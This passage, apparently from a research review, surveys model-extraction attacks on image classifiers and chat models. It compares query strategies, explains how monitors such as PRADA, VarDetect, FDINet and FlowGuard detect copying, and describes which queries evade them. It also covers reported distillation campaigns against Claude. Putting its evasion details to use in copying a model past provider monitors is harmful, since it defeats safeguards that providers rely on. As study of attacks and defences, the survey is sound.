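The copies learned the target's correct predictions far better than its errors, so a target that makes fewer errors is easier to match. Agreement can exceed the target's accuracy, although Oliynyk and colleagues call that accuracy a limit. A ResNet-34 copy of the SimpleNet target reached 91.95% agreement, slightly above the target's accuracy. A copy can also be more accurate than its target. The pretrained copy of the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch classified 96.67% of test images correctly, 3 points more than the target.

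Pretraining can help or hurt the attack, depending on whether both models are pretrained. With 45,000 generated images, a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch reached about 68% agreement with either target trained from scratch, but only 51.01% with the pretrained one. Atli and colleagues had found that targets trained from scratch were harder to copy, but all of their substitutes were pretrained. An attacker who knows how the target was trained may do best by training the substitute the same way.

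### Selecting or altering images from the same pool

The same study compares selection with perturbation more fairly than the twelve-attack comparison does, because both methods start from the same generated images. For selection, Oliynyk and colleagues used DFAL followed by k-Center. For perturbation, they queried each chosen image along with a version altered by DeepFool, so half of the queries after the seeds were altered images.

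Selection raised agreement in 9 of 12 experiments, with gains of 3.3 to 5.2 points at 10,000 queries. Perturbation lowered it in 9 of 15. Every altered image uses up a query that could have gone to a new one, so perturbation is a poor choice when the attacker can generate new images freely, which attackers with only a few dozen genuine samples cannot do.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Without either method, agreement with the pretrained target fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000. The results also cover only one kind of perturbation and one kind of pool.

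With selection and 10,000 queries, the copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch reached 78.51% accuracy and 78.55% agreement. ActiveThief needed 30,000 hard-label queries for similar agreement with a different CIFAR-10 target. Oliynyk and colleagues present their result as evidence that a data-free attack doesn't need millions of queries.

The low query budget depends on extensive outside knowledge. The substitute was pretrained on ImageNet, and the prompts for Stable Diffusion named the target's classes and many subtypes, including more than 20 kinds of bird. The target's label matched the class in the prompt for 91.40% of the generated validation images, so most labels only repeated what the attacker had already specified. Training a copy from the prompts alone, without the target's labels, would show how much the queries added, as it did for the similar attack by Shi and colleagues.

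### Why published scores rarely compare

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured transferability with DeepFool and got 0% to 16%. They suspect that DeepFool's changes were too small to transfer to the target. The scores of 80% or 90% in the ActiveThief experiments came from much larger changes, so the gap is weak evidence of which copies were better.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found that this problem is common. They reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. In the 12 that reported transferability, the largest change per pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 of the full brightness range. None of the three usual measures (accuracy, agreement and transferability) appeared in all 47 papers.

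The scheme sorts the papers by what the attacker knows. It has four kinds of data, three kinds of answer from the target, and two options for whether the substitute shares the target's architecture, which makes 24 scenarios. No scenario contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter were empty. Problem-domain data was the least studied of the four kinds, though such images may be easy to collect in practice.

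Many papers also leave out details that can change a score by more than the choice of queries does. Only 7 of the 47 stated whether the target was pretrained, and 18 stated whether the substitute was. Query counts can also be misleading, because 50,000 queries are one per training image for CIFAR-10 but more than eight per training image for the bird classifier in *Knockoff Nets*.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy and agreement together, state the target's accuracy, count labelled validation images towards the query budget and test each part of a new attack separately. They also argue that comparisons are only meaningful between attackers with the same knowledge. By that standard, the AdvPD attacks in the VarDetect paper should be compared separately from the rest of the twelve, because only the AdvPD attackers have genuine samples.

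That rule seems too strict for the choice between query strategies. An attacker deciding whether to photograph traffic signs or download ImageNet needs to compare attacks that use different data. A fair test would give every attacker the same labels, network and training time, include a baseline trained on the unaltered seeds, and count the effort of collecting those seeds.

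## How each kind of query looks to a detector

Attackers also have to consider whether the provider will notice the queries and block the account. Each class of query leaves a different statistical trace. Random noise looks nothing like a photograph. Altered problem-domain samples can look realistic individually, but the distances between many of them are unusually regular. Photographs from unrelated domains are natural and varied but show the wrong subjects.

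### PRADA and the distances between queries

The PRADA detector compares a customer's queries with one another and doesn't need to know what normal images look like. It works like this:

1. The customer sends an image, and the target predicts its class.
2. The detector measures the distance from this image to the nearest earlier one with the same predicted class. To save memory, it skips earlier images that were very close to others.
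3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. The test gives a score between 0 and 1, and a low score means a poor fit. The detector raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold δ.

Juuti and colleagues chose the normal distribution because distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow it, and they expected distances between honest queries to do the same. Real customers' queries may not fit this pattern, so each service needs its own threshold.

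Altered copies fail the test because the attacker's step size largely determines the distances. If an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit by 0.1, the copy lies at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original. Hundreds of such copies produce a spike in the distribution of distances, instead of the smooth curve an honest customer's queries would produce.

Pal and colleagues found that PRADA flagged Papernot's attack after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on GTSRB. PRADA did not flag ActiveThief on any of the three targets, even after 30,000 queries. The distances between ActiveThief's photographs vary much like those between an honest customer's images.

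Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, found the same weakness when they sent clothing pictures to a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the threshold set to let through 95% of honest queries, PRADA let through about 96% of the attack queries. But PRADA can catch some natural images. On a flower classifier, it let through only 17.65% of indoor scenes.

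Pure noise also goes undetected. Juuti and colleagues used uniformly random images to simulate one of their honest customers, and these caused no false alarms at suitable thresholds. PRADA detected line-search retraining only after 5,560 queries on MNIST and 5,020 on traffic signs, soon after the attack had switched from random images to line searches. An attacker who sent only noise would probably never set off an alarm, but would also get a poor copy of the model.

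### VarDetect and the distance from the training data

Pal and colleagues named the three classes of query when they developed VarDetect, a monitor that compares a customer's queries with the target's training data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other approximately reconstructs the image from that code. They trained it on the target's training images and on copies of those images blended with random noise. The training pushes each of the 32 numbers in a code towards 0 for clean images and towards 5 for noisy ones.

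VarDetect then encodes the customer's latest 100 queries and measures how far they are from the training data, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of codes *A* and *B*,

$$\text{MMD}(A,B)=\left\|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\phi(a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\phi(b)\right\|,$$

where φ turns each code into a list of features. Suppose *A* contains the codes −1 and 1, and *B* contains 0 and 0. Both sets average 0, so comparing plain averages would miss the difference. If φ(*z*) = (*z*, *z*²), the averages are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the MMD is 1. VarDetect uses a Gaussian kernel, which has the effect of comparing infinitely many such features.

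An alarm goes off when the MMD exceeds a threshold. Pal and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The table shows the highest threshold at which each kind of customer still set off an alarm, so queries with a higher number are easier to flag.

| Queries | Fashion-MNIST | GTSR | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AdvPD | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| NPD | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
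| Honest, unfamiliar classes (AltPD) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest, familiar classes (PD) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On images of traffic signs and house numbers, synthetic queries are the easiest to flag and non-problem-domain (NPD) queries are the hardest. On images of clothing, the thresholds used are too coarse to separate the three attacks.

The classes rank differently by how much the attacker keeps after VarDetect blocks the account. The next table gives the range of test accuracy within each class, from the paper's appendix.

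| Class | Fashion-MNIST | GTSR | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn | 6.78–7.56% | 3.28–5.19% | 11.05–14.57% |
| AdvPD | 74.37–76.68% | 54.07–60.16% | 36.24–42.77% |
| NPD | 9.96–12.24% | 5.76–7.59% | 11.90–15.67% |

Blocking made the Syn and NPD copies almost useless, but the AdvPD copies kept much of their accuracy. On clothing, the JSMA copy still reached 75.50%, compared with 84.66% without a defence. This is probably because the seed samples look like legitimate queries. VarDetect must collect 100 queries before it can raise an alarm, and by then these attackers have labels for many real problem-domain images, which are far more useful for training a copy than labels for noise or unrelated photographs.

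PRADA has the same limitation. In tests by Juuti and colleagues, it flagged Papernot's attack after 120 queries on MNIST and 430 on traffic signs, by which time the attacker had sent every seed sample.

Blocking reduced transferability in 35 of the 36 cases that Pal and colleagues tested. The exception was N I-FGSM on house numbers, where transferability rose from 39.75% to 50.02%.

The paper's text gives a threshold of 0.25, but the captions in its appendix give 0.5, so it is unclear which one produced these results. At 0.25, but not at 0.5, VarDetect would also flag honest customers who send unfamiliar types of clothing or traffic signs. Pal and colleagues report only whether each kind of customer set off an alarm, so their results don't provide a false-alarm rate.

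### FDINet and the target's internal features

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks using the features the target computes internally for each query. For each class, it selects 20 to 100 training images that the target classifies with high confidence. It then measures how far the query's features are from those of the selected images in the predicted class, at five layers of the network. A small classifier uses these distances to predict whether the query is part of an attack, and the system averages the predictions over a batch.

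The table shows the share of 500-query batches that each detector flagged on traffic signs. SEAT is a 2021 detector that uses a trained network to measure how similar queries are. JBA is Papernot's augmentation method.

| Batches | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBA (altered samples) | 97% | 74% | 88% |
| T-RND (altered samples) | 97% | 77% | 87% |
| Knockoff Nets (natural images) | 0% | 65% | 100% |
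| ActiveThief (natural images) | 1% | 55% | 95% |
| DFME (generated images) | 1% | 89% | 100% |
| DaST (generated images) | 16% | 85% | 100% |
| Honest customers | 9% | 4% | 0% |

These results probably overstate how well FDINet would detect an unfamiliar attack. Its classifier needs examples of suspicious images. For three of the four targets, Yao and colleagues took these examples from the test split of the same dataset that the simulated natural-image attackers used. The images did not overlap, but the detector had learned what that dataset looks like. For the fourth target, a face classifier, the two datasets differed, and FDINet still caught 93% of the natural-image batches.

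The natural images in this comparison were also close to the problem domain. The attackers sent traffic signs from another collection to the traffic-sign classifier and CINIC-10 photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier. An honest customer might send the same kinds of images, so a detector trained to flag them could cause many false alarms.

An outside test of FDINet found a much higher false-alarm rate. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) sent 200 generated images and 200 genuine ones to a CIFAR-10 classifier. FDINet flagged 53% of the genuine images. It detected every image from the DisGUIDE attack but only 54.5% of those from MAZE.

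With DisGUIDE, a different threshold would have removed most of the false alarms, because FDINet gave nearly all attack images higher scores than genuine ones. With MAZE, changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, because FDINet's scores separated attack images from genuine ones no better than chance. The MAZE result is surprising because MAZE works much like DFME, which FDINet detected every time in the original experiments.

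### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Schwarzer and colleagues proposed FlowGuard, which judges each query separately. It uses a generative model trained on genuine images to estimate how likely a query is under the training distribution, and rejects unlikely ones. It caught 96.5% of MAZE images and all DisGUIDE images, but also rejected 17% of genuine images. PRADA caught about 84% of MAZE images and 83% of DisGUIDE images, with no false alarms. These figures come from a single run on one dataset.

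Schwarzer and colleagues tested only generated images, and natural ones may be harder to detect. They note that generative models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to their own training images, as with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In that case, FlowGuard would fail to flag unrelated photographs.

Mei and colleagues' detector has the strongest recent results against natural images. It keeps features of each account's latest 16 or 32 queries, groups them by predicted class, and compares each group's average and spread with those of the training images in that class. A customer who sends only three of the ten digits therefore doesn't look suspicious just because the other seven are missing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest CIFAR-10 queries, the detector let through 0.03% of attack queries from CIFAR-100.

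*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied MMD to windows of 1,500 queries to language-model services. The detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows, every window made up entirely of attack queries, and 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attacks. Under the same protocol, an adapted version of PRADA flagged 7.3% of honest windows and 77.8% of pure attack windows, while SEAT flagged 13.6% and 100%.

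Attackers who know how a detector works can often weaken it, at the cost of sending more queries.

### Honest customers with unusual data

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause serious problems because most customers are honest. Suppose one customer in a thousand is an attacker, and a detector catches every attacker but also flags 1% of honest customers. Among 100,000 customers, it flags 100 attackers and 999 honest ones. Some defences act without a human check. For example, the one proposed by Mei and colleagues gives random answers to any query it considers malicious.

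Some honest customers send near-duplicates. A self-driving car approaching a road sign may photograph it many times, and the images differ only slightly, much like an attacker's altered copies. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs. With δ = 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms on traffic signs but missed the T-RND attack. Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack but caused many false alarms on the photograph sequences. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

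At an intermediate threshold of 0.90, the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of 50-query chunks with at least one false alarm, averaged 0.6%. At that rate, a customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 chunks, would trigger about 0.7 false alarms on average.

Other customers send the right kind of image from a different source. Mei and colleagues tested this with STL-10, a separate set of photographs with mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10. When the honest queries came from STL-10, their detector let through 5.69% of attack queries instead of 0.03%. A simpler rule, which flags queries the target classifies with low confidence, let through 57.80% instead of 34.46%.

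In each case, Mei and colleagues chose the threshold that let 95% of those honest queries through. A provider can't do this for customers whose data it has never seen. If a provider set the threshold using CIFAR-10 images, the detector might flag far more than 5% of STL-10 queries, and these scores don't measure how many.

Honest traffic also changes over time. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the MMD test from Liu and colleagues on real chat logs. The threshold was meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues had set their threshold and measured false alarms on random parts of the same datasets. Khilar instead set thresholds on past weeks and tested them on later ones, when users might have been asking about different things.

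Khilar proposed a detector that looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar topics. It had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% in the same experiment, but the experiment covered only 24 weeks, which is too few to measure such a low rate. Khilar points out that even a detector with no false alarms in 24 weeks could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 12%.

Khilar also simulated honest customers who used several accounts to test the model on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. The detector flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged extraction. The detector responds to groups of accounts that concentrate on the same topic, whether they are copying the model or evaluating it.

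## Choosing queries for language models

The three classes of query were named with attacks on classifiers in mind, and they fit less well when the target takes and returns text. An attacker can change an image slightly along the substitute's gradient, but can't change a word this way because words are discrete. Gradients can still help rank possible word swaps, as in HotFlip. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tried this for extraction in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, with little success.

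A general-purpose language model also has no narrow problem domain. A photograph of a tomato is outside a traffic-sign classifier's domain, but a question about tomatoes is an ordinary query to a chatbot.

A language model's answers also contain far more information than a classifier's labels. A 200-word answer, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, could in theory contain about 3,100 bits, compared with at most 3.3 for a hard label from a ten-class target. Real text is predictable, so it contains much less than this, but still far more than a label.

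### Random words and Wikipedia text

Krishna and colleagues attacked text models built for a single task, not chatbots. Each target was a fine-tuned copy of BERT, a language model that anyone can download. The attacker fine-tuned another copy of BERT on the target's answers.

"Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs" compared queries made of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary with real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. A sentiment classifier rated one random string, which included "remote Program finance add broader protection", 76.54% negative.

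For tasks with two-part inputs, the attacker also had to imitate the task's format. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three of its words at random. To make a question about a paragraph, the attacker drew words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. These questions were nonsensical even in the Wikipedia attack.

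The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, where the score is F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Random words | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD: find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
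| BoolQ: answer yes or no from a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The BoolQ copy was barely useful, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. It reached 72.7% with 50 times as many Wikipedia queries, which cost about $516.

Natural text helped most when queries were scarce. With a tenth of the SST2 budget, Wikipedia sentences gave 89.6% accuracy and random words 75.9%. With ten times the full budget, the gap was only 1.3 points. On SQuAD, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 3.6 over the same range.

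With hard labels instead of probabilities, the attacker who queried with Wikipedia text lost less than one point of accuracy on each of the three classification tasks, whereas image attackers often lost much more. The text tasks have only two or three classes, so the probabilities provided less additional information.

### Why random words work better than random pixels

Part of the difference is that a single word carries meaning, while a random pixel doesn't depict any part of an object. A collage of patches cut from photographs would be a closer visual equivalent of random words.

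The substitute's pretraining also matters. BERT has already learned how words relate to each other, so the attacker only has to learn how the target uses that knowledge. Krishna and colleagues tested this by training QANet, a smaller network without a pretrained language model. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real SQuAD questions and 58.9 when trained on its answers to Wikipedia queries, a loss of 20.6 points. BERT lost only 4.5 points in the same comparison. The lack of pretraining may also explain why random words did so poorly on full film reviews in the ActiveThief experiments, where the substitute was a small convolutional network.

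Noise usually fails on images, but it has occasionally worked. According to Krishna and colleagues, Nicholas Roberts and others reported high accuracy on handwritten digits in 2019, using images in which each pixel was randomly on or off.

Some nonsensical queries are much more useful than others. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD target models that differed only in their random seed and compared their answers. Agreement was 90.4 F1 on new real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random ones. Copies trained on the queries with the highest agreement consistently outperformed copies trained on the same number of queries picked at random.

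Preferring queries on which target models agree is consistent with query by committee, where the attacker looks for disagreement between substitutes. Disagreement between substitutes can reveal what they have yet to learn, but if equally good targets disagree, the answer probably depends on accidents of training and reveals little about the task. A real attacker can query only one target, so Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among substitutes instead. They did not test this approach, which would reverse the rule used in query by committee.

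Random words also become less useful if the target can mark questions as unanswerable. One such target did so for 97.2% of random queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries. The resulting copies scored 48.8 and 64.3 respectively, compared with 80.4 for the target. A chatbot that responds to gibberish with a clarifying question would presumably cause the same problem.

### Collected prompts and generated questions

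Researchers now mostly extract chat models with meaningful prompts, which they either collect or generate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks, each using 1,000 queries. The target was Llama 3.3 70B, and the substitute was a Llama 3.1 8B model.

Four attacks drew prompts from a pool built from 12 public datasets of conversations, maths problems and test questions. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into task-specific templates. QEDKS (query-efficient domain knowledge stealing) started from a few questions and generated more with templates and follow-ups.

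In the table, accuracy is the average over six tests. Similarity is BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely the copy's answers resemble the target's.

| Attack | Prompts | What the substitute learns from | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Pool | The target's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pool | Preferring the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
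| LoRD | Pool | The target's answers and repeated samples of its own | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Pool | A second network that tells the two models' answers apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | Templates | Short answers cut from the target's text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Generated | The target's full answers | 59.10% | 0.349 |

SeqKD and QEDKS give the fairest comparison of prompts because both train directly on full answers. Generated questions gave 2 points less accuracy and slightly more similarity. However, five of the six tests used new questions from datasets that were also in the pool, so the attackers who used the pool had something like problem-domain data. On TruthfulQA, the only test whose dataset was not in the pool, QEDKS scored highest of all six attacks, at 33.90% compared with 31.82% for SeqKD. This is only one test, but it suggests that the pool's advantage came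 from resembling the tests.

The form of the answer also mattered. Model Leeching beat SeqKD by more than 4 points on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but lost by 7.4 points on maths problems, where a short answer leaves out the working. It also produced the copy whose answers least resembled the target's.

More queries didn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, SODA's rose slightly, and QEDKS and Model Leeching got worse. At 10,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA copies also resembled the target much less and repeated themselves more. The substitute was already a capable chat model, so it had less room to improve than an untrained image classifier, and further training could degrade its existing abilities. The main results omit the substitute's scores before the attack, so they don't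 show whether any of the six methods improved it.

In tests by its developers, a better training method saved more queries than a better choice of prompts can. In *"Yes, My LoRD."*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) drew prompts at random and changed only how the substitute learned from the answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, their method, LoRD, reached its best score with about 87% fewer queries than standard training. But in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, LoRD was 3.7 points less accurate than standard training with the same number of queries. The saving may therefore depend on the task or the models.

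### Questions suggested by the target

ActiveThief's selection rules use the substitute model to choose queries, and QEDKS applies the same idea to generated questions. QEDKS, described in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan et al., 2026), finds important terms in a field such as medicine, queries the target model about their definitions and relationships, and then uses the substitute's errors and uncertainty to refine later questions.

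Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) argue in *MapSteal* that a substitute model's errors are a poor guide for choosing queries. In a preliminary test, the substitute got 179 medical questions wrong but answered 129 of them correctly after rewording. The wording had caused many of the errors, so further questions on the same subjects might have been wasted.

MapSteal takes its suggestions from the target instead:

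1. The attacker prepares some starting questions, 35 in the main medical experiment.
2. The attacker sends one of them and receives an answer, an explanation and proposals for what to ask next.
3. A program discards malformed or duplicate proposals and queues the rest.
4. The program picks the starting question that has so far led to the fewest answered follow-ups, and turns its oldest waiting proposal into a question.
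5. When the budget runs out, the attacker trains the substitute on all the answers and explanations.

In one run, a question about acute appendicitis led to one about elderly patients, and then to one about elderly patients with cognitive impairment.

The target was GPT-4.1, and the substitutes were Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. With 500 answers, MapSteal had the highest average score in 12 of 18 combinations of substitute and test, and an adapted version of QEDKS led in the other six. On the three medical tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.2% before training, 47.8% with QEDKS and 48.9% with MapSteal.

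Most of MapSteal's improvement came from very few answers. The average was 47.3% with 40 answers, and the other 460 added 1.6 points. The number of starting questions also made little difference, since one gave 48.0% and 20 gave 48.2%.

More varied questions, which k-Center is designed to select, did not produce a better copy either. A simpler version of MapSteal covered 231 subjects instead of 147 and produced fewer near-duplicates (8.5% compared with 30.8%), but its copy scored 1.2 points lower. The simpler version also phrased and filtered questions differently, so the result doesn't show that repetition is harmless.

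These differences are small, and each configuration used only one set of questions. The error ranges cover repeated training on the same answers, not repeated querying, so a one-point lead could be due to chance. Yushun Dong also co-authored the QEDKS, MapSteal and six-attack papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The tests measure only accuracy, which matters to an attacker but doesn't show whether the copy makes the same mistakes as GPT-4.1.

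### Reported distillation campaigns

AI companies call large-scale copying of a model through queries a distillation attack. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The most detailed public accusations come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

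According to Anthropic, the prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills, mainly coding, reasoning and software tool use. Some asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which yields worked examples for training. Others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria, and the grades can serve as rewards when another model learns by trial and error. DeepSeek's prompts also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic believes were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics.

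Many of these prompts would look normal on their own. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic found it suspicious that tens of thousands of variations on such prompts arrived, all aimed at the same skill. MiniMax also redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release.

Some campaigns may have used real conversations as queries. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, mentions companies that sent Claude their own users' conversations. If that is right, these companies had plenty of real problem-domain data and little need to invent prompts.

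The US government has made broader accusations. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

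The dates in at least one part of the advisory can't all be right. It says that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, well after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

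Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but the February announcement describes this evidence without reproducing it. The announcement also gives the number of exchanges but no measurement of how much the copied answers improved any model.

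In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. This estimate can include only the copying that Anthropic can recognise.

The academic experiments were much smaller than Alibaba's alleged campaign, which was about 15,000 times as large as the biggest query budget that Liu and colleagues tested. An attacker at that scale can discard most of the answers and keep the best, so a two-point difference between prompt strategies at 1,000 queries is a poor guide to which queries such an attacker should send.

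### Which parts of the classification carry over

The synthetic class still works for narrow text classifiers, where random words are a clear example. For chat models it is too broad, because it hides the most important difference between random words and a MapSteal question. The MapSteal question isn't based on a natural sample either, but it is a sensible medical question written with the help of a model trained on vast amounts of human text.

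Almost no query strategies for language models belong to the adversarial problem-domain class if it requires gradients. QEDKS and MapSteal use the same underlying idea, since both expand a small set of relevant questions. However, they derive the new questions from templates, the substitute's errors or suggestions generated by the target, rather than from gradients.

Almost any sensible prompt lies within a chatbot's domain, but an attacker usually wants to copy a particular skill. The distinction between problem-domain and non-problem-domain queries therefore depends on that skill. For someone copying Claude's programming ability, coding tasks are problem-domain queries and cookery questions are not. The same prompt can belong to different classes for different attackers.

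The separation between making inputs and choosing them also mostly applies to language models, since an attacker can select from a pool of real conversations or generated questions. But the scheme doesn't cover the form of the answer. Someone attacking an image classifier has to accept whatever labels the service returns. With a language model, the attacker can use the prompt to request one letter, a full solution or a grade, and each produces different training data from the same problem.

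Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe attackers by their query budget, data budget and "interface profile" (how they interact with the service), without reference to a problem domain. They applied this description to antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the target's answers to make them less useful for training, and found that whether the defence counts as effective depends on the assumed attacker.
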